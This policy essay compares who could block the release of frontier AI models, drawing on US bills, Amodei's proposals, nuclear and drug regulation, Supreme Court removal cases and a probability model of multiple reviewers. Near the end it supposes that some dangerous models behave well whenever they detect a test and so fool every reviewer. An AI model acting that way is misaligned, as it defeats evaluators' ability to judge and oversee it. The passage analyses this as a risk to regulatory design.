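China has the stronger veto but uses it mostly to control what chatbots tell people. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment requires developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them. Many of the forbidden topics are political. A model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking. The rules also concern services to the public in mainland China, while several Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

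The European power is better aimed at catastrophic risk than China's but applies at a later stage, and Europe could lose access to a model that stays on sale everywhere else. A developer has two months to challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, and the decision stays in force during the challenge unless judges suspend it. A Chinese company has much less chance of beating its regulator in court. An American law that copied China's timing would need an appeal like the EU's, because an official who can block a launch by not answering has a lot of power over the applicant.

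### What Congress might add

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Few of them deal directly with who may stop a release.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, which could include the weights, the code and the training data. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would owe a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

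The bill's veto is limited because it requires developers to take part in testing before deployment but does not clearly require them to pass. A developer that handed over everything and got an alarming result could argue that it had complied and was free to launch. The secretary of energy would report to Congress within about a year on how permanent oversight should work, so the sponsors seem to have left the hardest question for a later law. In the meantime, the department could delay a launch by asking for more material, since the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and provides no special appeal.

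The main bipartisan text in the House is a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward in June 2026. It would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The existing programmes cannot block a release, so writing them into law would not create a veto. The override might stop a state from creating one by passing a ban like the one New York dropped. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

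The November elections will probably change these plans, because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Lotz found that calls for new restrictions were already growing before the end of the month. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill and that some senators want a special AI committee. President Trump could still veto any bill Congress passes.

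The most detailed recent plan comes from a developer. In the June essay, Amodei proposed that a government agency or approved private testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only for these risks, and there would be protections against favouritism.

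*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, goes much further. It would require developers to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. The government could block a training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would also hold back models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards, even if no disaster seemed imminent. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train" and thinks it got less attention than it deserved.

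That attention went to the proposed speed limit, which would make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each model quickly designs the next and people lose track of what is changing. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times reads the shorter period as a sign of commercial pressure, which is fair, though Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait.

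Suppose a developer finishes such a model on March 1, 2027. The different periods would end on these dates:

| Rule | What has to wait | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | Using the model to improve future models | March 15 |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Release to other trusted partners | March 31 at the latest |
| Amodei's proposal, 60 days | Using the model to improve future models | April 30 |
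| Amodei's proposal, 90 days | The same | May 30 |

The speed limit would not itself delay customers. In principle, the company could sell the model on March 2 while its own researchers were still waiting to use it to develop the next one. That makes sense if the main worry is runaway self-improvement, but an enforceable rule would have to define what counts as improving a future model. Using the new model to fix a bug in shared training code, for example, could easily be classed either way.

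The proposals differ most in who can say no and how a company could challenge the answer:

| Proposal | Who could say no | Trigger | Clock | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | The Energy Department, in effect, until the developer cooperates | More than 10^26 training operations | None | No special route |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Nobody, in the existing programmes it would make permanent | None for a veto | Three-year override of state laws | Not needed without a veto |
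| Amodei, June 2026 | The government, after outside tests | A computation threshold, then unacceptable risk in four areas | None stated | Protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The government or a qualified agency | Training, internal use or release; capabilities ahead of safeguards | 60 to 90 days before use on successors | A "defined administrative process" |

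A government that can block a model for any reason can use the threat to get something else, such as favourable treatment for a political ally or weaker limits on military use. Amodei's insistence on a proper process addresses this danger. Written grounds, a deadline and court review would make such abuse harder. The plan is vaguer about these safeguards than about the risks, and Congress would have to supply the details. Whether the agency should be independent of the president is a separate choice.

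OpenAI has asked for less. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that the essay includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Under the proposal as written, every developer would keep the final say over its own models.

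### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules it can afford and its smaller rivals cannot. Testing, audits and on-site evaluators cost much the same whether a developer has 50 staff or 5,000. Officials would also need expert advisers and recruits, and the obvious candidates work at the leading companies. Developers of open-weight models have the most to fear, because they could not promise to withdraw a model that later failed a test.

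The objection has some force because Anthropic is in the lead, and a pause is worth more to a company that is ahead. Karpf adds that Anthropic had made a profit two quarters running when Amodei first asked for everyone to slow down. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic, although Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay.

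In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this brought charges of hype or regulatory capture. The content of his plan is better evidence against the charge of capture than Anthropic's willingness to be criticised, which proves little. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single national rule and immunity for anyone who follows it. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, agrees with both of Amodei's proposals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

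A rule for models above a high capability threshold applies first to the leading developers, which now include Anthropic, and may never reach a small company with a specialised product. But it would burden a newcomer that was catching up, because by then the tests would reflect the leaders' methods. Congress could reduce that burden by funding the tests and letting small developers run them on public computing facilities.

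The voluntary system is open to the same objection. The administration worked out its framework with large companies in private, and Fortune reports that smaller labs were unhappy about not being informed. A startup cannot prepare for a threshold it has not seen, while its biggest competitors can discuss that threshold with officials. Published rules with a right of appeal would leave large companies less room to shape the system in their favour.

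## Could an independent body hold the veto?

In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body that licenses civilian reactors and exports of nuclear fuel, refused to allow a uranium export to a power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. President Carter overrode the refusal, and Congress then voted on whether his decision should stand.

### The uranium for Tarapur

The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply Tarapur's fuel for 30 years. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and in March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a two-year grace period, the Act allowed a country without nuclear weapons to buy American fuel only if it accepted international safeguards at all its peaceful nuclear facilities, which India refused to do.

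The Act also laid down who decides, in a procedure set out in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2155*:

- The State Department gives the executive branch's view on whether an export would harm American security, normally within 60 days.
- If that view is favourable, the NRC decides whether the export meets the legal criteria.
- If the NRC cannot find that it does, the commission must publish its reasons and send the application to the president.
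- The president can authorise the export anyway, after determining that withholding it would seriously damage non-proliferation goals or endanger national security.
- The president must explain to Congress why the export should go ahead despite the NRC's decision. Congress then has 60 days of continuous session to block it by concurrent resolution.

The commission could not block an export by delaying its decision, because after about 120 days the president could usually authorise the export without waiting for the commission.

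On May 16, 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to approve two fuel shipments of almost 20 tonnes each and some replacement parts (*Memorandum and Order*, 1980). The decision depended mainly on a cut-off date. The State Department argued that the grace period covered the fuel because the exporter had applied before September 1979 and had reasonably expected to ship before March 1980. The commissioners thought Congress had meant the cut-off to be firm, and voted 4 to 0 that the exports did not meet the criteria. They added that this was not "a recommendation one way or the other" on whether the fuel should go.

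One of them, Victor Gilinsky, wrote separately that the State Department had already told the commission that Carter was prepared to authorise the export if the commissioners refused. He also pointed out that India had enough fuel to run the reactors until early 1983, so there was no need for a quick decision.

Carter signed the order on June 19. He argued in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement. India might then feel free to reprocess the fuel it already had, which would yield plutonium. Carter also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. These were reasonable concerns for a president, but the NRC had no authority to consider them.

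On September 18 the House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, and that the Senate rejected the resolution on September 24 by 48 votes to 46. The export went ahead because blocking it required both chambers. It would have been blocked if two senators had switched sides, but since *Chadha*, majorities in both chambers would no longer be enough.

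India did not at first receive all the fuel Carter had approved. In April 1981 its foreign minister told parliament that the first shipment had arrived but the second had not, according to the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). The Carter administration had promised Congress that later shipments would have to meet the stricter rules, and by then American officials were suggesting an end to the agreement. The foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1982) that in July 1982 they proposed that France take over the supply.

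The NRC failed to stop the export, but its refusal made the export much harder to repeat. The refusal forced the president to give his reasons in public during an election campaign, and it probably contributed to the promise about later shipments.

The commission could not overrule a refusal by the executive branch, though the executive branch could overrule the commission's. An NRC official denied a later application for Tarapur because the State Department had recommended denial and the NRC's own rules required it to follow such a recommendation (Peterson, 1986).

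### How two regulators approve a product

Reactor licensing and drug approval are the usual models for a licence to release an AI system. Both put the burden of proof on the applicant.

| | New reactor | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | NRC | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| What the applicant must show | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public | Safety, and substantial evidence that the drug works |
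| If the regulator does nothing | No licence | No sale |
| Time for a decision | About four years for the newest large reactors; a 2025 order demands 18 months | A target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, usually after a 60-day initial check |

The reactor rule is a single sentence in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Burden of proof*. The times given for drugs exclude the earlier clinical trials, which usually take several years.

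Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Later in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so reviewers no longer had to act every 60 days to keep a dangerous drug off the market.

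The older default still applies to small, early trials. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency orders it to wait, but it needs the agency's approval before general sale.

### What wrongful approvals and delays have cost

The FDA's best-known recent mistake was approving the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

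Few approvals go that badly. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a new warning or a withdrawal, but companies withdrew only three.

Delay also kills people, though its victims are harder to identify. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, provided the agency met review deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years, so on these figures the faster system clearly did more good than harm.

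Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers may have rushed the hard cases. Extra staff and a tight deadline both speed up a review, but only extra staff increase the capacity to find faults.

Nuclear accidents are too rare for this sort of count to show much about how often the NRC is wrong. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, only three months after the reactor entered commercial service, does show that a licence does not guarantee safety.

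President Trump argued that the NRC is too slow in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two reactors that the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump also argued in the order that the commission guards against remote risks and ignores the harm from other sources of power, such as air pollution.

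The figures overstate the regulator's role. From 2012 to 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies have finished only the two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Vogtle's owners waited about four years for the licence and then took more than eleven to build the first of the two reactors. Cheap natural gas and high construction costs stopped most of the others. But safety rules raise construction costs, so the NRC's effect went beyond the four-year wait.

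An AI regulator would have a harder job than either agency in one respect, because there is no equally settled way to prove that a frontier model will not help with a cyberattack or evade its developer's control. Drug reviewers can ask for a controlled trial, and reactor engineers can calculate how often a pump is likely to fail. If the law puts the burden of proof on developers before comparable tests exist for AI, the regulator has to block nearly everything or accept weak evidence.

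### Who can dismiss the regulator?

Neither agency is independent in the legal sense. The FDA never was, because it is part of the health department and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. Congress designed the NRC to be independent, with five commissioners whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection rested on a 1935 Supreme Court decision that the Court has since overruled.

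The earlier case began when President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy differences. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal, reasoning that the agency's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive branch's. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

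In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court refused to extend this protection to an agency with a single head. It left the protection in place for multimember commissions, so a commission remained a lawful model for an independent AI regulator.

President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 and cited only a conflict with the administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by 6 votes to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the government, and the majority classed all three as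 executive work.

In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of upsetting more than a century of practice, going back to the first modern independent agency in 1887. Roberts replied that the legislative veto had also been common before *Chadha* struck it down.

An agency that licensed frontier models would almost certainly fall under this ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the majority's broad test, under which an agency exercises executive power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Refusing OpenAI or Google a licence would meet that test.

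The ruling left a few kinds of protection open or intact:

- **The Federal Reserve.** In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld protection for the central bank's governors because of its distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor it fired argue her case.
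- **Specialised courts**, such as the Tax Court. The majority left these for another day.
- **Bodies with no executive power.** The majority cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform.
- **Lower-ranking officials.** The Court did not settle how far Congress can protect officials whom an agency head appoints.

A new AI agency can't qualify for the Federal Reserve's exception, because the majority tied that exception to the national banks of the early republic. Even the FTC, which is 111 years old, didn't qualify.

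Congress can still discourage interference by requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that includes at least one vote from the minority party. These rules work best where a company needs the agency's approval, because a president who fires the dissenters may leave too few members to approve anything. The Senate can then refuse to confirm replacements it doesn't trust. But a feud between the president and the Senate could hold up every release, even harmless ones.

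States have more freedom. The ruling concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it does not stop California from creating a commission whose members the governor cannot fire. Congress could still override such a commission by law.

### What the White House did to the NRC

The administration had started to treat independent agencies as subject to presidential control well before the ruling. The executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), dated February 18, gave the White House three main powers over them. Agencies had to submit significant draft rules for review. The budget office could stop them from spending on particular activities, where the law allowed. The president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law became binding on every executive branch employee. The order exempted only monetary policy.

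The NRC refused the Tarapur licence because it read the grace period differently from the State Department. Under the third power in the 2025 order, an attorney general who agreed with the State Department could have settled that question before the commissioners voted.

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran to 2029. He was the first NRC member fired by a president since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The dismissal e-mail gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to WBHM's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Hanson did not challenge his removal, according to the law firm Morgan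 Lewis's *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026).

By February 2026 the White House was reviewing all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) draft rules and had moved some of the agency's authority to the Department of Energy (Camacho 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*). Protection from dismissal would not have prevented that transfer, because a regulator can lose authority without anyone who runs it being dismissed.

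Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* rightly notes that the commission was never wholly independent, because presidents choose its members and senators confirm them. It argues that the independence worth keeping is the freedom to finish a safety evaluation without outside pressure. Hanson's dismissal is still troubling by that standard, since a commissioner who has seen a colleague fired without explanation has reason to worry about delivering unwelcome findings.

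The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that favours nuclear power, objected, warning that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors, according to E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency’s leadership*.

### A scientific panel that the president can overrule

The Tarapur procedure suggests a different design, in which an expert finding blocks a step unless an elected official publicly overrides it. For AI, a panel might find that a model's safeguards are too weak for its capabilities. That finding would block the release unless the president signed an order explaining why it should go ahead.

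This splits the decision sensibly. The panel answers the technical question, and the president decides whether something else, such as an ally's urgent need, matters more. The split also leaves a clear record of who took the risk.

An override may be too easy, as it was when Carter's officials announced that he intended to override the NRC before it had ruled. Requiring a president to explain an override restrains the president only if someone uses the explanation to oppose it, as the House did in 1980 and the Senate nearly did.

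The FDA's handling of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, shows that others can act on advisers' public objections even when the regulator doesn't. In November 2020, 10 of the agency's 11 outside advisers voted that the main positive trial was not good evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. But because the advisers' objections were public, some hospitals declined to offer the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid for it only in clinical trials. Its maker dropped it in 2024.

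After *Slaughter*, whether the members could be protected from firing would probably depend on how much power the panel had. If its finding legally blocks a company, a court is likely to call that executive power and let the president fire the members. The protection would be more likely to survive in court if the panel only investigated and reported, while the law forbade the commerce secretary to approve a release until the report was public. Even then, a president could leave the panel short of staff. The May 2025 order, for example, cut the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety to the minimum the law requires.

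### Private auditors

Congress could instead require a certificate from a private auditor before a release. Auditors can hire quickly and pay market salaries, and the president cannot fire them.

The U.S. Constitution limits how much regulatory power a private body can have. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it accepted a revised coal law in which private boards proposed prices and a government commission approved them. The Court confirmed the distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it let a private company help run a telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions.

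An auditor's refusal could therefore matter a lot but probably could not be final. An agency would have to set the standards and hear appeals, and after *Slaughter* the president would control that agency. Private auditors would put a step between the White House and individual decisions but would not remove its influence.

The bigger worry is who pays the independent body. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when actual emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely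 to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

A law on AI audits could adopt all three changes at low cost. Randomly assigning auditors would be the hardest, because few firms can test a frontier model and many of them want consulting work from the developers. Judging whether a model is safe is also a far less settled skill than measuring smoke from a chimney.

Insurers can act as gatekeepers too. Nuclear operators must carry private insurance, and The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) predicts that premiums will rise for companies that cannot show careful risk analysis now that the NRC is weaker. Insurers can base those premiums on decades of reactor records, but they have almost no comparable data for a catastrophe caused by AI. A large enough loss would also bankrupt both the insurer and the developer.

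### Sweden's inspectorate

Sweden gives arms export decisions to a specialist agency but lets politicians comment first. The law bans military exports unless the agency, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, founded in 1996, grants a permit. The constitution forbids ministers from telling an agency how to decide a particular case of this kind, but the inspectorate can refer especially important cases to the government.

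Before a difficult decision, the director-general can consult the Export Control Council, whose members come from the parties in parliament. The council meets in private and only advises. Companies can ask early whether a deal is likely to get a permit, so politicians can raise objections before a buyer has signed anything.

The Swedish arrangement resembles the informal review of American arms sales in some ways. It is broader because small parties have a voice, but weaker because nobody can place a hold on a sale. It is just as secret, and a party that supported a sale in private will find it hard to criticise that sale later.

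The inspectorate takes foreign policy and the national interest into account without needing a minister's order. It withdrew permits for exports to Turkey in 2019 after Turkish forces attacked northern Syria. It began approving exports again in September 2022, when Sweden needed Turkey's consent to join NATO, and openly cited the NATO application as a reason.

The United States could copy the council more easily than the agency. After *Slaughter*, Congress could not protect the director-general from removal by the president, but it could create a council of its own members to advise on chip exports or model releases. The council would have to stay outside the agency, because a federal appeals court held in 1993 that officials of Congress could not sit on the Federal Election Commission, even as non-voting members.

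### Is distance from politics worth having?

The main argument for a specialist body is that some questions, such as whether a model can design a pathogen, have better and worse answers regardless of what voters prefer. Specialists who stay for years can also learn from earlier cases and treat similar applicants alike, which the executive branch failed to do with the H20 and H200 chips. Both refusals and approvals are easier to accept from an agency with no stake in the next election. A hospital deciding whether to trust a new model would learn more from a respected regulator's approval than from the developer's assurance.

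The FDA's history suggests that an agency can keep much of its independence without protecting its officials from dismissal. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency when it wanted to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge found that politics had driven her decision and ordered the government to lift the restriction. The FDA's officials had no special job security, but a court was willing to check the written record against the legal standard.

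As with export licences, courts are less help against an unsafe approval. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that doctors who objected to the agency's rules on an abortion pill could not sue, because the rules had not injured them. Nuclear law, by contrast, lets people ask for a hearing if a licence may affect their interests. A law on AI could do the same, but it would have to define whose interests are affected by a model that anyone can use.

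#### Capture

Specialists can end up serving the industry they regulate. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of December. The commission let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. The NRC was a fully independent commission, so shielding a regulator from the president does not stop it from favoring industry.

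An AI regulator would be more exposed to industry influence than a nuclear regulator, because it would depend on a handful of developers for its recruits and, if it were funded by fees, for its budget. Funding it from general taxation would help, as would a long waiting period before officials can join a developer.

Moving the decision to the White House would not prevent capture, because one sympathetic adviser is easier to win over than a commission that must publish its reasons.

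#### Accountability

In *Slaughter*, Roberts argued that when one elected person is in charge, voters know whom to blame. He also doubted that independent agencies escape politics, because an agency the president cannot control tends to listen to Congress instead. For the second point he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

The argument is strong for choices about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical research. It is weaker for individual technical findings, since few people would base their vote for president on one reactor licence or one AI model. Congress can make the value choices itself by writing the standard into law, and leave the agency to apply it. The ruling has also largely answered the objection for federal agencies, because a president who can fire the commissioners is responsible for what they do.

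#### Staff

A shortage of staff may be the most practical obstacle. The Regulatory Review argues that the NRC was struggling with new reactor designs even before it lost its independence, and that an overwhelmed agency under pressure to hurry is likely to approve whatever it receives. The May 2025 order required the commission to cut staff overall and decide faster, although it allowed more staff for licensing new reactors.

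A regulator without enough experts also relies on the companies it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after a flight-control system pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. Regulators had not fully understood the system.

Money would solve part of the staffing problem. The normal federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, far less than a leading AI developer pays an experienced researcher, but Congress already lets financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission set higher salaries. In 1992, Congress introduced fees that let the FDA hire hundreds of reviewers, and the usual time to approve a standard drug fell by roughly half within a decade. An AI agency would review far fewer products than the FDA and might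 need only a few hundred people, but they would need to be able to find faults that the developer's own staff had missed.

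## Which holder and which rules suit which decision?

When an agency finds a fault the developer missed, it answers a technical question, but someone still has to decide whether the fault should stop the release. Each candidate veto holder is better than the others at some part of that decision.

### The best case for each holder

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for the executive in *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788 to defend the proposed Constitution's single president. He credited one person with "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" and thought these qualities fade as more people share a decision. Secrecy matters if the evidence against a release is a working cyberattack, or if the evidence against a chip buyer comes from a spy. He also argued that sharing power among several people "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility", because each can claim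 that the others overruled them.

The launch of GPT-5.6 in 2026 shows how fast an administration can act. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and the company agreed. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Congress could hardly have arranged the limited release or cleared the broad one that quickly. But no statute specified what tests the model had to pass, how long officials could take or where OpenAI could appeal, so Hamilton's argument about responsibility fits this case less well.

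Having a single decision-maker also makes outcomes more variable. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares political authority to a fortune divided among investment managers of uneven ability. With fewer managers, the average return stays the same but results vary more, because one bad manager does more damage. The reversal on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips was an example of this variability.

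Hamilton also thought a numerous legislature was "best adapted to deliberation and wisdom" and best at winning the people's confidence. He considered speed in a legislature "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement slows bad plans and checks the majority. This is a good argument for letting Congress settle questions of value, such as whether to supply a rival's AI industry at all, but a poor one for having its 535 members interpret one model's test results.

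An independent body offers expertise and steadiness. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its steadiness also helps a developer planning a year ahead know which test it will face. But *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes the usual view among political scientists that countries with more vetoes keep their commitments better but adapt more slowly. Slow adaptation would be harmful here because tests for frontier models go out of date quickly.

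The developer knows the system best. Its staff see a model's failures months before anyone else, while outside testers depend on what the developer gives them. The developer can also switch off a hosted model without asking permission. But it earns the revenue from a launch, which is why Jacobs, a California Democrat, says in the same release that "no industry gets to police itself".

### What another veto adds

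Even if every holder is good at something, giving all of them a veto would make the status quo harder to change. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is required for such a change. Change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their views move apart.

Whether that makes AI safer depends on the status quo. If a model stays unreleased until an agency and the president both agree, either can prevent the release. But if a release goes ahead unless Congress enacts a ban, the House, the Senate or the president can allow it by rejecting the ban (leaving aside a veto override).

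An extra veto can also have no effect. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows that a veto player whose position lies between those of two others never changes the outcome, because it also prefers any change that both of them prefer. Suppose the president wants to allow most chip sales to China, Congress wants to allow very few, and both must agree to a sale. Giving a veto to an agency whose position lies between theirs would block only sales that Congress would already block.

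That model is about people who want different things. People who want the same thing still make mistakes, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, work out how a group's voting rule combines them. Suppose a project goes ahead if at least k of n reviewers approve it, and each approves independently with probability p. The chance that it goes ahead is the sum, from j = k to n, of

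C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n.

Three hypothetical reviewers of frontier models each catch 70% of dangerous releases and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones, so each approves 30% of dangerous releases and 90% of safe ones.

- If any one of them may veto, a dangerous release gets through only when all three miss it. The chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so they catch 97.3%. A safe release needs three approvals, with a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so they wrongly stop 27.1%.
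- If stopping a release takes a majority, they catch a dangerous one when two or three object. The chance is (3 × 0.7² × 0.3) + 0.7³ = 0.441 + 0.343, or 78.4%. They wrongly stop a safe one with probability (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that 5% of releases are dangerous. Out of 1,000 releases, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe:

| Rule | Dangerous releases that get through | Safe releases wrongly stopped |
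|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 15 | 95 |
| Majority of three | 10.8 | 26.6 |
| Any one of three | 1.35 | 257.45 |

Replacing one reviewer with three, any of whom can veto, prevents another 13.65 dangerous releases and wrongly stops another 162.45 safe ones. That is 11.9 safe releases stopped for each dangerous one prevented, so the stricter rule is better if a dangerous release does more than about 12 times the harm of wrongly stopping a safe one.

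A majority of three beats a single reviewer on both counts, so anyone who can use three reviewers should compare the stricter rule with a majority. Compared with a majority, the stricter rule prevents 9.45 more dangerous releases but also blocks 230.85 more safe ones, and the break-even point rises to about 24. The break-even point also depends heavily on how common dangerous releases are, and reaches about 127 if only 1% of releases are dangerous.

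A model that might help someone build a pathogen could easily exceed either figure, but one that sometimes gives bad legal advice probably would not.

#### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, which is optimistic for AI because evaluators use similar tests, hire from the same companies and rely on the same documents from the developer. Sah adds that people who confer can contaminate one another's information.

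Suppose 20 of every 100 dangerous models fool every reviewer, perhaps because they behave well whenever they detect a test. Each reviewer catches 70 of the other 80, so each still catches 70% overall. Three reviewers with a veto each now catch 79.8% of dangerous models, down from 97.3%, and still wrongly stop 27.1% of safe ones. The break-even point against a single reviewer rises from 12 to 33, and the break-even point against a majority rises from 24 to about 141.

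Shared false alarms have a milder effect, because reviewers who object to the same safe models block fewer safe models in total than reviewers who object to different ones. Even so, a second reviewer who uses different methods is worth more than a third who repeats the first one's tests.

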